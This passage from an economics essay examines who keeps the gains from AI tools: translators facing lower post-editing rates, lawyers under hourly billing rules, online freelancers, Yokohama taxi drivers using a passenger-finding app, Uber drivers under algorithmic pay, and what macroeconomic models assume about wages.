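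Experiments suggest that many translators fall short of 1.8. In 2010, Plitt and Masselot tested 12 translators on software documentation and found that post-editing raised hourly output by an average of 74%, with individual gains ranging from 20% to 131%. Läubli and colleagues ran a similar test in 2019 with newer software and banking texts. Translators working from German into French became about 60% faster, but those working into Italian gained only about 9%. The translators in the 2019 test could already reuse stored translations of similar sentences, which left less time for machine translation to save.

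The table applies these speeds to a translator who normally translates 500 words an hour.

| Work | Words an hour | Rate per word | Hourly earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation from scratch | 500 | €0.09 | €45 |
| Post-editing, 9% faster | 545 | €0.05 | €27 |
| Post-editing, 60% faster | 800 | €0.05 | €40 |
| Post-editing, 74% faster | 870 | €0.05 | €43.50 |
| Post-editing at the break-even speed | 900 | €0.05 | €45 |
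| Translator's own AI at the old rate, 60% faster | 800 | €0.09 | €72 |

Even working 74% faster, the translator earns slightly less per hour than before, while the agency's cost for 1,000 words drops from €90 to €50. A subtitler now paid $1.50 per minute of video would have to work 3.3 times as fast as before to earn the same per hour. Nobody in the 2010 experiment came close to that speedup, so the subtitler's hourly pay has almost certainly fallen, unless AI speeds up subtitling far more than other translation.

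Terribile's 2024 analysis of 90 million words from one language company's records found that post-editing was usually faster than translation, but speeds varied enormously, so averages can mislead. A bad draft takes longer to fix, and a translator paid by the word isn't paid for the extra time. Probably for this reason, most freelancers in both Belgium and Switzerland told Girletti and Lefer that they would rather charge by the hour for post-editing. Agencies in Belgium seldom agree to this. Swiss freelancers who post-edit for direct clients mostly charge by the hour, at an average of 94 francs, about the same as for revising a human translation.

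Translation software has improved a lot since these tests, and some translators may now comfortably exceed 1.8 times their old speed. In Merali's 2024 experiment with 300 professional translators, each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model let translators finish 12.3% sooner and earn 16.1% more per minute, including bonuses. But the experimenter, unlike an agency, had no reason to cut the payment per task when translators sped up.

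The last row of the table describes a translator who uses their own AI tool on a job the client ordered and priced as a translation. This translator speeds up as much as the second post-editor but earns €72 an hour instead of €40. An agency that supplies the machine draft knows about the gain before it sets the price. It usually can't see what software a freelancer uses at home, although a client may forbid outside tools to protect confidential text.

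A lower rate also gives translators a reason to check less. Mark Rawson, who translates between English and Chinese in Taiwan, told the Financial Times that careful post-editing is "two or three times harder" than translation because he has to check both texts at once. Another translator described worrying about missing an error while having to churn out text to maintain an hourly rate. If clients notice few of the errors that translators miss, the translators who check least will earn the most per hour.

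### Lower rates and lost work

Translators who say AI has reduced their income may mean that they are paid less per word or that they get fewer words to translate. Suppose the translator in the table used to translate 600,000 words a year in 1,200 hours and now only post-edits, working 60% faster.

| Year's work | Words | Paid hours | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 600,000 | 1,200 | €54,000 |
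| Post-editing, same hours | 960,000 | 1,200 | €48,000 |
| Post-editing, same number of words | 600,000 | 750 | €30,000 |
| Post-editing, a quarter fewer words | 450,000 | 563 | €22,500 |

If the translator gets enough orders to fill the same hours, income falls by €6,000, or 11%, but filling those hours takes 60% more text. If clients send the same amount of text as before, income falls by 44%, and 450 previously paid hours become free for other work.

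Few translators have switched entirely to post-editing. *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI* (Bowker and Rodrigues, 2026) cites a 2025 British survey in which post-editing made up an average of 23.5% of respondents' work. If a quarter of the 600,000 words moved to post-editing, the translator in the example would earn €48,000 for about 1,090 hours, and average hourly earnings would barely change.

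Clients are also taking some work away from translators entirely, which makes the rate per word irrelevant for those jobs. In China, nearly 30% of translation tasks now go to the customer with no human involvement and about 40% are post-edited, according to industry figures from a talk by the head of a Beijing translation school, reported in *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* (樊, 2026). The Financial Times has also heard that more companies are dropping post-editors because they are satisfied with the machine's version.

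Translators began losing work before ChatGPT. Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after Google Translate became available as an app in 2010, and found lower translator employment where people used it more. Translators' share of American jobs has since fallen almost 20% from its peak, and their typical wage is now consistently below the economy-wide average, according to the Financial Times. Those figures exclude freelancers, who may have done worse.

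### What translators report about their income

In Belgium, 49% of the freelancers in Girletti and Lefer's survey were dissatisfied with their income and 38% were satisfied. In Switzerland, 27% were dissatisfied and 60% were satisfied. In both countries, the most common complaint was that income was low or falling, and 21 people mentioned a declining workload, mostly because of AI. Respondents were asked how they felt about their income rather than how much they earned.

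Quebec's translators seem to have similar worries. Bowker and Rodrigues surveyed members of the province's professional association in late 2025, and 175 completed the survey. Most said AI had affected their work, and more agreed than disagreed that they were moving from translation to post-editing. Many believed they had lost work or clients. About 29% were thinking of leaving the profession because of AI, and another 18% were undecided. Nearly half had more than 20 years' experience, so some of those thinking of leaving may have been close to retirement anyway. The survey does not cover rates or incomes.

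The European Language Industry Survey first recorded an overall fall in freelancers' prices and workloads in 2024. A year later, 57% of freelancers said they earned enough from the work, and 23% were considering leaving it. The number of respondents had dropped from 919 to 654. If some of the missing freelancers had already quit translating, the results make the profession look healthier than it is.

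In *The Landscape for Linguists in 2026* (2026), the Chartered Institute of Linguists (CIOL), a British professional body, describes a gradual shift from producing translations to a wider range of language services, with "widespread concerns". In its poll about the year ahead, 42% of linguists were pessimistic, and CIOL reports that they often mentioned less work and low rates for post-editing. The other 58% were optimistic or neutral.

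A separate European survey from 2024 had more positive results. About 70% of its 600 respondents said their rates had risen or stayed the same, and only 35.5% reported less work. The surveys may disagree partly because of how people interpret "rates". A Belgian freelancer whose agency still pays 10 cents a word for translation, but now sends mostly post-editing, could truthfully say that the translation rate has not changed.

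### Why some specialists keep their rates

Translators commonly respond to AI by specialising. A client who needs drug trial documents or a contract translated has more to lose from an error, fewer qualified people to choose from, and often a reason to keep the text away from outside software. Machine translation also tends to be worse in subjects and languages with little training data.

虎嗅网's *AI翻译冲击下，翻译行业从业者面临生存困境与转型抉择* (2026) describes Anna, who runs a small translation company in China. Rates for written translation fell from 350–500 yuan per 1,000 characters to 150–200 or less, although the earlier figure seems to be for high-end work, which would exaggerate the drop. Anna moved into medical work. Her company can now charge direct clients up to 8,000 yuan for a day of high-end interpreting, compared with 3,500 in 2017, and its annual income has recovered to 600,000–700,000 yuan after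 halving during the pandemic. But interpreting at a live medical meeting is harder to automate than translating a document, so her success is weak evidence of how specialists who only translate text will fare.

Expertise may not protect translators' pay if their work comes through an agency. The translator who told the Financial Times that agencies had halved their rates works on legal and financial texts. In Girletti and Lefer's survey, about three quarters of freelancers in both Belgium and Switzerland were specialists, yet the Belgians were much less satisfied with their income. One difference is that 78% of the Belgian translators worked for agencies, compared with 41% of the Swiss. Belgian agencies paid about a quarter less per word than direct clients did, and Swiss agencies paid over a third less.

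Direct clients can cut rates too. In Belgium, their average rate fell from 13 cents a word in 2018 to 12 cents, while agencies' rates held steady. Switzerland's higher living standards and more experienced translators may also explain much of the difference in satisfaction. Still, a translator who deals directly with the client can explain what an error would cost and quote a price for the whole project. Almost none of the freelancers in either country quoted project prices, which would let them keep the time they save.

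### What a lawyer may charge for

When a law firm bills by the hour, its client is like an employer who pays a piece rate that falls automatically as the worker gets faster. Suppose a contract review takes a lawyer ten hours at $500 an hour, and AI cuts the time to six hours. The client's bill falls from $5,000 to $3,000 without any negotiation.

A law firm that bills by the hour cannot charge for the time AI saves. The American Bar Association, the largest lawyers' organisation in the United States, explained in Formal Opinion 512 in July 2024 that a lawyer who has agreed to charge for time may bill only for time actually spent. In the opinion's example, a lawyer takes 15 minutes to enter information into an AI tool that drafts a court document. The lawyer can charge for those 15 minutes and for the time needed to check the draft, but not for the hours it would have taken to write the document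 without the tool.

Lawyers also generally cannot charge a client for learning to use AI tools that they will use for other clients. A firm should treat ordinary software as overhead, but it may pass on a fee for using a tool on a particular client's case if the client has agreed.

With a fixed fee of $5,000, the firm would still collect the full amount if the review took six hours, and would earn $833 an hour instead of $500.

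The ABA also warns that charging the same fixed fee may be unreasonable if AI lets the lawyer finish much more quickly. Its opinion is advisory because each state sets its own rules for lawyers, and the Virginia State Bar took a more permissive view in 2025. The Virginia bar's ethics committee reasoned that time is only one of several factors in a reasonable fee, so lawyers do not automatically have to charge less for equally valuable work.

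Both positions have good arguments. A client who agreed to pay $5,000 got the contract review at that price and avoided the risk that it would take 15 hours. If the firm must return the saving when work goes quickly but bear the loss when it goes slowly, it has little reason to offer a fixed fee. But many clients cannot judge how much work a legal task requires and rely on the lawyer not to take advantage of this. The ABA's warning seems more persuasive for an individual hiring a lawyer for a divorce than for a bank with its own legal department.

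### Associates and partners

The saving is split again inside the firm. Associates, lawyers who own no share of it, usually earn a salary, while equity partners own the firm and divide its profit.

Suppose the associate who reviews the contract earns $100 an hour, or $1,000 for the ten hours the review took before AI. The review now takes six hours, but the associate still earns $1,000 for the same ten hours, including the four that are now free. The firm's income depends on the type of fee and on whether it can sell those four hours to another client for $500 each.

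| Fee | Client pays for the review | Firm's income, freed hours unsold | Firm's income, freed hours sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 an hour, without AI | $5,000 | $5,000 | No freed hours |
| $500 an hour, with AI | $3,000 | $3,000 | $5,000 |
| Fixed fee of $5,000, with AI | $5,000 | $5,000 | $7,000 |

An hourly firm with plenty of other work loses nothing, because it still sells all ten hours. If it has no other work, the partners lose $2,000. A fixed fee protects them from that loss, but they earn more only if the firm sells the freed hours or employs fewer associates. If it sells the hours and ten partners share profits equally, each gets another $200. The associate gets nothing extra unless the firm raises salaries or bonuses.

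An associate can even lose money, because many large firms pay a bonus only to those who reach a yearly target for billable hours. Suppose the target is 1,900 hours and an associate spends 380 of them on work that AI shortens by 40%. Those 380 hours become 228, so the associate has to find 152 hours of other billable work or miss the bonus. Like the Sialkot cutters who disliked the new die, this associate has a reason to say that the tool doesn't work. A firm can prevent this by lowering the target or by crediting fixed-fee work with the hours it took before AI.

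Large firms are investing heavily in AI despite the risk to their billable hours. LawFuel's *Kirkland’s $500 Million AI Bet Isn’t About Speed* (2026) reports that Kirkland & Ellis, the first law firm with more than $10 billion in revenue, is spending $500 million of its own money on an AI platform. This is less than 5% of a year's revenue, but the partners could otherwise have shared it. The article presents the investment as a bet against hourly billing, which fits the arithmetic above, because a firm that makes its lawyers faster gains most if it charges by the job.

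A&O Shearman has announced an even larger commitment of $1.1 billion. Most of this is lawyers' time rather than cash, according to LawFuel's *A&O Shearman’s $1.1bn AI Bet Is Paid Mostly in Billable Hours* (2026). The cost of that time depends on what else the lawyers would have done. In the example, an hour taken from a paying client costs the partners $500, while an hour that would have been idle costs them nothing extra.

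### Fees and profits in 2026

So far, firms seem to have kept hourly billing and done well from it. LawFuel's *BigLaw Spent a Fortune on AI. It Still Bills by the Hour* (2026) reports that large firms have increased their spending on technology by 9.7%, and that their spending on organising past work so that lawyers and AI tools can reuse it has risen 37.2% since 2021. These firms still mostly bill by the hour. The Thomson Reuters Institute reported in January 2026 that American firms had raised their hourly rates by roughly 7% in 2025 and that profits had grown by more than 10%.

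A firm can take the saving back from clients by raising its hourly rate. If AI cut the time for all of a firm's work by 5%, a rate increase of 5.3% would restore every bill to its old level. A firm that saved 40% of its time, as in the contract review, would have to charge $833 an hour instead of $500. With rates rising 7% a year, that would take between seven and eight years. But rates were already rising quickly before most lawyers used AI, so the recent increases do not show that firms are making up for lost hours.

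Those hours may not have been lost. Clio, which sells law firm management software, says AI is increasing billable hours, according to The Professions Cloud's *Clients Are Doing the AI Math* (2026). Lawyers may be using the saved time to take on more clients. AI can also help them record work they used to forget to bill, much as a scribe's fuller notes let a physician bill more for the same visit. Some of the increase may therefore be extra revenue from work lawyers were already doing.

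The same article cites Everlaw, another legal software company, which says that companies' own lawyers are using AI to send less work to outside firms. Both findings could be true, since a firm may bill more hours overall while losing its simplest work. Both companies sell AI products, so they have an interest in showing that lawyers benefit from them.

A client whose own lawyers use AI also knows how long a contract review takes. It can refuse to pay for ten hours, or ask for a fixed fee of $3,500 next time. LawFuel's *UK Law Firms Are Finally Coming for the Billable Hour* (2026) describes a growing share of work in Britain with fixed or value-based prices. Under fixed fees, firms will keep the gain only until clients renegotiate, as agencies did with translators' rates. Top firms are in a stronger position than most translators, because a company facing a large lawsuit or takeover will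 not usually choose its lawyers by price alone.

### Online freelancers

Online marketplaces such as Upwork should be good for comparing these ways of charging, because clients there hire freelancers both by the hour and for a fixed price. Clients and freelancers on these sites can generally agree on the price themselves, whereas a ride-hailing app's algorithm sets the fare.

The first studies after ChatGPT's release found modest losses. Hui, Reshef and Zhou compared Upwork freelancers in occupations that were more and less exposed to it. Those in writing-related work got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less, which implies about 3% less per job. A strong record did not protect freelancers from these losses. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu found a larger drop on another marketplace, where new posts for writing and coding jobs fell 21% within eight months relative to posts for jobs that AI could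 not easily do.

These results describe the effect of a much weaker chatbot over a few months, and later evidence shows larger losses. New translation projects on major marketplaces fell by almost 50% in the two years after ChatGPT's release, according to Oxford Internet Institute data in the Financial Times. This simple before-and-after comparison may include a wider decline in online work after the pandemic. Teutloff and colleagues accounted for earlier trends in a 2025 study and found that demand for skills ChatGPT could replace, such as writing and translation, was 20–50% lower than expected. Demand for people who could build AI chatbots nearly tripled.

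AI may also make it harder for good freelancers to stand out. In 2025, Galdin and Silbert studied applications on Freelancer.com, where a carefully tailored proposal used to signal a capable worker. Now anyone can generate one. They estimate that, without this signal, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Freelancers who can't show that they are better than others will struggle to charge more, whether by the hour or by the project.

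None of these results shows whether fixed-price freelancers kept more of the gain from AI than hourly ones. A marketplace's records show that an hourly freelancer who finishes a job sooner earns less for it, but they don't show that a fixed-price freelancer who does the same earns more per hour. Researchers would need to know how long fixed-price jobs take, which a marketplace has no need to record because the price doesn't depend on it.

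Teutloff and colleagues found that demand fell most sharply for jobs lasting one to three weeks. Clients are probably more likely to offer a fixed price for a short, well-defined job than for a long one. If so, fixed-price contracts, which let freelancers keep the time they save, are most common in the work where demand is falling fastest.

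## Taxi and ride-hailing drivers

Taxi and ride-hailing companies log how long each job takes and how long the worker waits for the next one, information that online freelance marketplaces often lack. Drivers usually earn a share of the fare or a fee for each trip, and nothing while they look for a passenger. A tool that helps drivers find passengers sooner should therefore raise their hourly earnings even if fares stay the same.

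### An AI that finds passengers

In December 2019, a Japanese technology company gave about 500 taxi drivers in Yokohama free use of AI Navi, an app that predicts where passengers are likely to be and suggests a route for an empty taxi. *AI, Skill, and Productivity* (Kanazawa, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2022) analysed 62,309 searches for passengers by 520 drivers over 29 days. The drivers could turn the app on and off as they liked.

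Kanazawa and colleagues found that the app shortened searches by 5.1% when they compared searches by the same driver and adjusted for the district, date and hour. Without these adjustments, searches averaged 15.6 minutes with the app on and 11.7 minutes with it off, because drivers tended to turn it on when passengers were scarce. A second method gave nearly the same result. It relied on the fact that drivers turn the app on sooner in unfamiliar districts, and that passengers decide where a ride ends.

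The app helped drivers who were worse at finding passengers, judged by their records from the previous two months. It cut search time by 7.4% for the least skilled third and by about 6% for the middle third, though the latter could be due to chance. The most skilled third saved no time. The gap between the top and bottom thirds narrowed by 14%. These figures are imprecise. Kanazawa and colleagues' 2021 draft used a different selection of trips and found that the less skilled half saved 10% of their search time and the gap narrowed by about 30%. But the pattern matches the call centre, where newer agents gained most from the AI assistant.

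### What a commission driver keeps

The drivers worked for taxi companies, which usually paid them 45–60% of the fares they collected, with a guaranteed minimum. The companies also paid for fuel.

Drivers spent 58% of their working time searching for passengers. A 7.4% cut in search time therefore shortens the cycle of finding and carrying a passenger by 4.3%, which leaves time for about 4.5% more rides. If a driver collects ¥4,000 an hour in fares, the app would raise this to ¥4,180. At a 50% commission, the driver would get ¥90 (about 65 US cents) of the extra ¥180, a pass-through of 50%.

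The real gain may be smaller, because the app searches for the likeliest passenger without accounting for the length of the trip. The average fare was 3.2% lower with the app on, although this could be due to chance. Kanazawa and colleagues consider the drop too small to offset the 5.1% saving in search time, but that saving allows only about 3% more rides. A 3.2% lower fare would therefore cancel the gain unless the cheaper rides were also quicker. For the least skilled third of drivers, one estimate puts the drop in fares at 3.9%, which would cancel most of their 4.5% gain.

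A driver whose commission falls short of the guarantee earns nothing more from an extra ride, like the slower windscreen installers at Safelite. Less skilled drivers are the most likely to be in that position.

A taxi company might also offer new drivers a lower commission if the app lets beginners find passengers almost as quickly as veterans. Yasutora Watanabe, who co-wrote the study, calls AI a "deskilling" technology because it reduces skilled drivers' advantage (University of Tokyo, *AI narrows the productivity gap*, 2025). The study has no data on drivers' pay, so it cannot show whether companies did this.

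### Why most drivers ignored the app

Sixty-one percent of the drivers never turned the app on, and nearly half of those were less skilled drivers. Less skilled drivers as a group used it in only about 5% of their searches. The Sialkot cutters resisted a die that lowered their hourly earnings, but drivers on commission would earn more if this app worked as intended.

Kanazawa and colleagues suggest that drivers may not have noticed the app's benefit. A 7% saving is just under a minute per search, and luck makes far more difference. In their 2021 draft, they add that taxi drivers in the area were 61 on average, so many may have found the app hard to use, and that some may have disliked software that could replace their main skill. Another possible explanation is that shorter rides cancelled most of the gain, so drivers who ignored the app lost very little.

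### One driver's gain and another's lost fare

Suppose the app sends a taxi to a corner where a passenger is about to appear, and another taxi would otherwise have picked up that passenger two minutes later. The first driver gains a fare, the second loses one, and the total number of fares stays the same.

The trial could not detect such losses, because only about 6% of Yokohama's taxi drivers had the app and they rarely used it. If every driver used it and the number of passengers did not change, the average driver would have no more rides than before. Kanazawa and colleagues acknowledge this problem but point out that passengers would still benefit from shorter waits, which might persuade more people to take taxis. Drivers as a group can gain only from those extra passengers.

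### How higher fares stopped raising drivers' earnings

Drivers may not keep the gain from a growing number of rides where anyone with a car can start driving. Hall, Horton and Knoepfle (2023), in *Ride-Sharing Markets Re-Equilibrate*, studied how Uber's fare changes in 36 American cities between June 2014 and January 2017 affected drivers' earnings. Drivers then received a fixed share of each fare, so a higher fare meant more money per trip.

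Drivers' hourly earnings rose by about 6% in the first week after a 10% increase in the base fare. By the eighth week, the gain had shrunk to about 1%. The long-run estimate is 0.7%, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

The main reason is that the share of working time drivers spent carrying passengers fell by about 7%. The higher pay attracted more drivers and led existing ones to work longer, while the higher price deterred some passengers. Uber also charged surge prices (temporary increases at busy times) less often, so the average price rose by about 8% instead of 10%. Together, the higher average price and the smaller share of time with passengers left hourly earnings almost unchanged.

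The same process worked in reverse when Uber cut fares, which it did more often than it raised them. Drivers worked less, and those who remained were busier. But similar earnings do not make drivers equally well off, because busier drivers use more fuel and wear out their cars faster. Hall and colleagues tried to subtract these costs, but their estimate was too imprecise to show how much the costs mattered.

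Hall and Knoepfle were Uber employees and shareholders, and their finding is convenient for a company that had repeatedly cut fares. But Uber had no right to review the manuscript, and drivers' earnings were not already changing before fares changed. The same mechanism appears among American estate agents. A 2003 study by Hsieh and Moretti, which Hall and colleagues cite, found that agents did not earn more where houses were expensive, although they received a fixed percentage of the price. The higher commissions attracted more agents, so each sold fewer houses.

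### From $20 an hour to $24 and back

AI could have a similar effect by matching drivers with passengers more efficiently. For example, Hall and colleagues mention assigning drivers their next passenger before the current ride ends.

Suppose 100 drivers each complete two trips an hour and receive $10 per trip, so they earn $20 an hour. Better matching shortens passengers' waits and attracts 20% more bookings. The same drivers now complete 2.4 trips an hour each and earn $24. If people can earn only $20 in similar jobs, some of them will start driving. Once 120 drivers share the 240 trips, each again completes two trips an hour and earns $20.

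| | Drivers | Trips an hour | Trips per driver | Driver's hourly earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 200 | 2 | $20 |
| Better matching | 100 | 240 | 2.4 | $24 |
| After 20 more drivers join | 120 | 240 | 2 | $20 |
| Better matching, but no extra bookings | 100 | 200 | 2 | $20 |

If the extra $4 faded evenly over eight weeks, a driver working 40 hours a week would gain about $640 in total. Passengers would still have shorter waits, and the platform would keep collecting its cut of 40 more trips an hour. The 20 new drivers would also benefit if they preferred this work to their previous jobs.

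The gain from better matching might last longer than the gain from a fare increase, because better matching attracts passengers while higher fares deter them. It would also last longer in a city that limits the number of drivers. Physicians are at the opposite extreme from Uber drivers, since new physicians take years to train.

### When the driver's pay no longer follows the fare

In this example, a driver still receives $10 per trip, but a platform can change that too. In Britain, Uber used to charge passengers for distance and time and keep a fixed 25% of the fare. It began replacing this system with *dynamic pricing* in London in early 2023. An algorithm now sets the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately, based on location, time, the chance of a cancellation and other factors that Uber does not disclose.

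Uber had started a similar change in the United States by 2022. Drivers had been asking to see the pay and destination before accepting a trip, and according to The Markup's *Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities* (2022), Uber argued that the new system was more transparent because it showed them both.

Suppose a passenger pays £20 and Uber keeps 25%, leaving the driver £15. If an algorithm predicts that the passenger would pay £24 and Uber charges that, the driver gets £18 under the fixed 25% cut. If Uber sets fares and driver pay separately, it can charge £24 and still offer the driver £15, which raises its share to 37.5%. It could offer £14 if it expects a nearby driver to accept.

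The TUC, the federation of British trade unions, argues that dynamic pay works by "continually probing what rates workers will accept". Uber's chief executive told investors in 2024 that the company wanted to offer "the right trip at the right price to the right driver", based partly on drivers' behaviour. This could mean sending airport trips to drivers who like them, or low offers to drivers who rarely refuse. A letter from the Office of Senator Mike Lee (2026) asked two companies for internal documents on how they set fares and drivers' pay.

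### What British drivers' records show

Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, examined 1.5 million trips by 258 British Uber drivers, who had used data protection law to obtain their own records. They found that average inflation-adjusted pay fell from £22.20 an hour in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after. The hours include waiting time, and the pay is before costs such as fuel.

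Most of the fall in hourly pay came from drivers spending more time waiting. Pay per hour spent driving to a passenger or carrying one fell much less, from £37.01 to £35.91. Dividing pay per working hour by these figures implies that drivers were busy for about 60% of their working time before the change and 53% after it. If they had stayed as busy as before, their pay would have fallen only to about £21.50 per working hour.

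So an influx of drivers may explain more of the loss than the new pay formula does. Several drivers in the study blamed Uber for recruiting too many drivers, which costs the company little because it does not pay for waiting time. Binns and colleagues say their data cannot separate the effect of dynamic pricing from changes in demand, traffic or the number of drivers. The drivers who volunteered for the study may also have had more complaints about Uber than most. But 93 of the 114 drivers with records for both years earned less per hour after the change.

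Uber's median share of a fare also rose, from 25% to 29%, although the mean stayed at 25%. On some trips Uber kept more than half the fare, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid.

Even if the average percentage Uber takes per trip is unchanged, its share of total fares can be larger, because its percentage was higher on expensive trips. Suppose it keeps 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare. The average percentage is 25%, but Uber keeps £17 of the £50, or 34%. Binns and colleagues estimate that the amount Uber kept for each hour a driver was on a trip rose 38%, from £8.47 in 2020–22 to £11.70 in 2023–24. Some of this increase may reflect general inflation, and Uber has to pay its other costs out of the amount it keeps.

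Pay became harder to predict, too. A model trained on trips from 2022 could not predict what drivers earned per trip in 2023. Models trained on trips taken after the change predicted it well, so drivers may eventually learn which trips are worth taking under the new system.

Uber called some of the study's claims "totally false", according to the BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline*, and said that all drivers see what they could earn from a trip before accepting it. That is a fair answer to the complaint about transparency, but it does not address the fall in hourly pay. Hourly pay also depends on how long a driver waits for the next trip, which the earnings shown for one trip do not reveal.

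### American estimates from 21% to more than 50%

American audits give different estimates of how much of the fare platforms keep. *FairFare* (2025), which used data contributed by drivers, found that platforms kept 33% on average, and more on airport trips and during surge pricing. The drivers had guessed 55%. The platforms' share peaked around 2021 and 2022, fell until early 2024 and then rose again, so it has not risen steadily since algorithms began setting pay.

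The workers' advocacy group NELP cites a higher estimate from Columbia Business School in its *Unpacking Uber Lyfts Take Rates July 2025 Update* (2025). In that study, Uber's share rose from about 32% when it introduced upfront pricing (its American version of algorithmic pay) to 42% by the end of 2024.

A newer study by Columbia's Len Sherman covers nine years and about 50,000 trips, but only three drivers, in Dallas, Miami and Tampa. The trade newsletter The Rideshare Guy reports that the gap between fares and drivers' pay began to widen in 2019, when Uber cut its payments, and grew sharply after upfront pricing began in 2022. According to Jalopnik's *Uber's Rising Rideshare Fares Aren't Helping Its Drivers With Inflation*, the three drivers' take-home pay barely changed while fares rose. Uber disputes Sherman's figures and says it kept an average of 21% of each fare in the third quarter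 of 2025.

Estimates of Uber's share differ partly because they count different things. NELP's *Unpacking Uber & Lyft's Predatory 'Take Rates'* (2025) reproduces an Uber pay statement that shows 17% of passengers' payments going to Uber and 45% to the driver. Uber attributes the other 38% to taxes and operating costs. Uber's share rises to 55% if one counts everything the driver did not receive, and is 27% if one excludes the 38%. Insurance and taxes are real costs, so 55% overstates what Uber gains, but drivers are still worse off if those costs rise and reduce their share.

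Algorithmic pay may also be spreading to other work. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *How artificial intelligence uncouples hard work from fair wages* examined 500 companies that sell AI for managing workers. It judged that products from 20 of them, including software for customer service and health care, were highly likely to influence pay through automated monitoring. The study assessed what the products can do, so it does not show how many employers use them to set pay or whether wages fell.

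### Lyft's 70% guarantee

Lyft partly restored the link between fares and pay in February 2024, when it guaranteed drivers in some large markets at least 70% of passengers' payments each week. It also began showing them how it divided each fare. In *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies*, Li, Liu and Sundararajan (2026) compared Los Angeles, where the policy started, with two neighbouring markets that got it three months later.

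Drivers covered by the policy worked 8.6% to 33.3% more hours for Lyft, depending on the comparison method, and earned more per hour. Hall and colleagues found that extra hours cancelled out the gain from higher fares, but Lyft's drivers completed more trips per hour even as they worked more. Li and colleagues found that having more drivers available attracted more passengers.

Drivers may have shifted some of the extra hours from other apps. In preliminary results, drivers who worked for several platforms responded most strongly. If drivers were switching from Uber to Lyft, the same guarantee from every platform would have a smaller effect. Three months is also a short time for new drivers to join.

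NELP objects that Lyft calculates the 70% after deducting fees. If a passenger pays $30 and fees take $8, the guarantee is 70% of $22, or $15.40, which is 51% of what the passenger paid. A guaranteed percentage also provides no income to a driver who has no passengers.

### Minimum pay and waiting time

Governments can set a minimum too, but its value depends on whether it covers waiting. A California law that voters approved in 2020 guarantees drivers 120% of the local minimum wage, but not for time spent waiting for a job. At the state's 2025 minimum wage of $16.50, the guarantee is $19.80 an hour. A driver who is on a job 60% of the time would be guaranteed only $11.88 for each hour on the app, before paying for fuel and the car. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth cites a worker-led study that put California drivers' earnings at $6.20 an hour after the law passed, apparently after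 expenses. That study did not isolate the law's effect.

The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that Uber drivers are working whenever they are logged in and available. Binns and colleagues report that Uber still pays drivers only from when they set off to collect a passenger.

New York City's minimum pay per trip accounts for the time drivers spend waiting for passengers. The formula combines rates per minute and per mile, but this simplified example uses only minutes. Suppose the city wants drivers to earn at least $30 an hour, or 50 cents a minute. If drivers across the city have a passenger for 60% of their working time, the minimum for each minute of a trip is 50 ÷ 0.6, or about 83 cents, and a 15-minute trip pays at least $12.50. If more drivers join and the share falls to 50%, the minimum rises to $1 a minute and the same trip pays at least $15. The average driver still earns $30 an hour,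 so new drivers no longer reduce the gain.

The platform now pays for drivers' extra waiting time, which gives it a reason to limit how many people can drive. Drivers who keep access to the app benefit, while others lose the chance to work, as casual dockworkers did after the 1960 agreement. The platform may also raise fares and lose passengers. Li and colleagues argue that a guarantee like Lyft's avoids these problems, but they did not test a government minimum.

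A minimum of this kind also affects who gets the gain from better matching. If AI raises the share of time with passengers from 60% to 72%, drivers complete 20% more trips, but the minimum falls from 83 cents a minute to 69. A driver on the minimum still earns $30 an hour, and the whole gain goes to the platform or its passengers. To share in it, drivers would have to ask the city for a higher hourly target, just as Oldham's spinners had to press for a higher standard wage when machines improved.

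## What forecasts of AI's effect on incomes assume about pay

Economists who model AI's effect on a whole economy usually leave out pay contracts, because they cannot track every bonus target, platform fee and cut in pay rates. Most assume the textbook labour market, in which pay equals the value of the output that one more worker would add. In these models, AI changes wages only by changing that value.

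### How a productivity gain becomes a wage

Acemoglu (2025), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, treats the economy as a long list of tasks, some done by people and some by machines. The gain from AI follows from a short formula:

productivity gain = share of tasks that AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks

If AI affected 5% of tasks and cut their cost by 15%, the economy would produce about 0.75% more from the same resources. Acemoglu estimates a gain of less than 1% over ten years, but his estimate relies on studies of tools much weaker than today's. If AI affected 30% of tasks and cut their cost by 30%, the same calculation would give a gain of 9%.

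In this kind of model, AI affects wages in two opposing ways. It takes over some tasks, which reduces demand for workers, and it makes output cheaper, which raises demand for the tasks people still do. Acemoglu predicts that AI will widen the gap between income from capital and income from work, and finds no evidence that it will reduce inequality among workers. Even a tool that mainly helps less skilled workers could leave them worse off. If new customer support workers resolve 30% more issues but the number of issues stays the same, an employer needs fewer of them, and each extra worker is worth less to the employer.

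In the main scenario of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), 10% more AI raises output per worker by about one percentage point more than it raises wages. Wages still rise, so workers are better off, but their share of income shrinks. For example, if output per worker rose by 3% and pay by 2%, a labour share of 60% would fall to 59.4%.

*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) focuses more on which workers gain. It divides workers into people AI can replace, such as translators and support agents, people who build AI, and other people who use it, such as doctors and teachers. A translator who competes with AI cannot charge more for a page than the AI costs, so translators' pay falls as AI gets cheaper. Doctors' pay grows in line with the economy. AI engineers' pay grows faster because every other industry has to outbid the AI companies for them.

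The model's equations tie the engineer's wage to the translator's. While AI is still displacing translators, the ratio of the two wages is proportional to

*A*^(1/*α*),

where *A* is AI's productivity and *α* is the share of AI's production cost that pays for engineers. If *α* is one half, a 10% rise in *A* widens the ratio by 21% (1.1 × 1.1), however many translators or engineers there are. In the competitive version of the model, labour is the only thing needed to build AI, so all income is somebody's wage and there is no profit for employers to keep. If one company has a monopoly on AI, it charges more and slows adoption. Translators then lose less and engineers gain less, but the economy produces less and the monopolist keeps a profit.

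These models in effect assume that everyone is paid like a freelancer, with a new price for each order. That fits translators who get work through agencies reasonably well, but it fits hourly support agents poorly, because their wage stays the same when they start using an AI tool.

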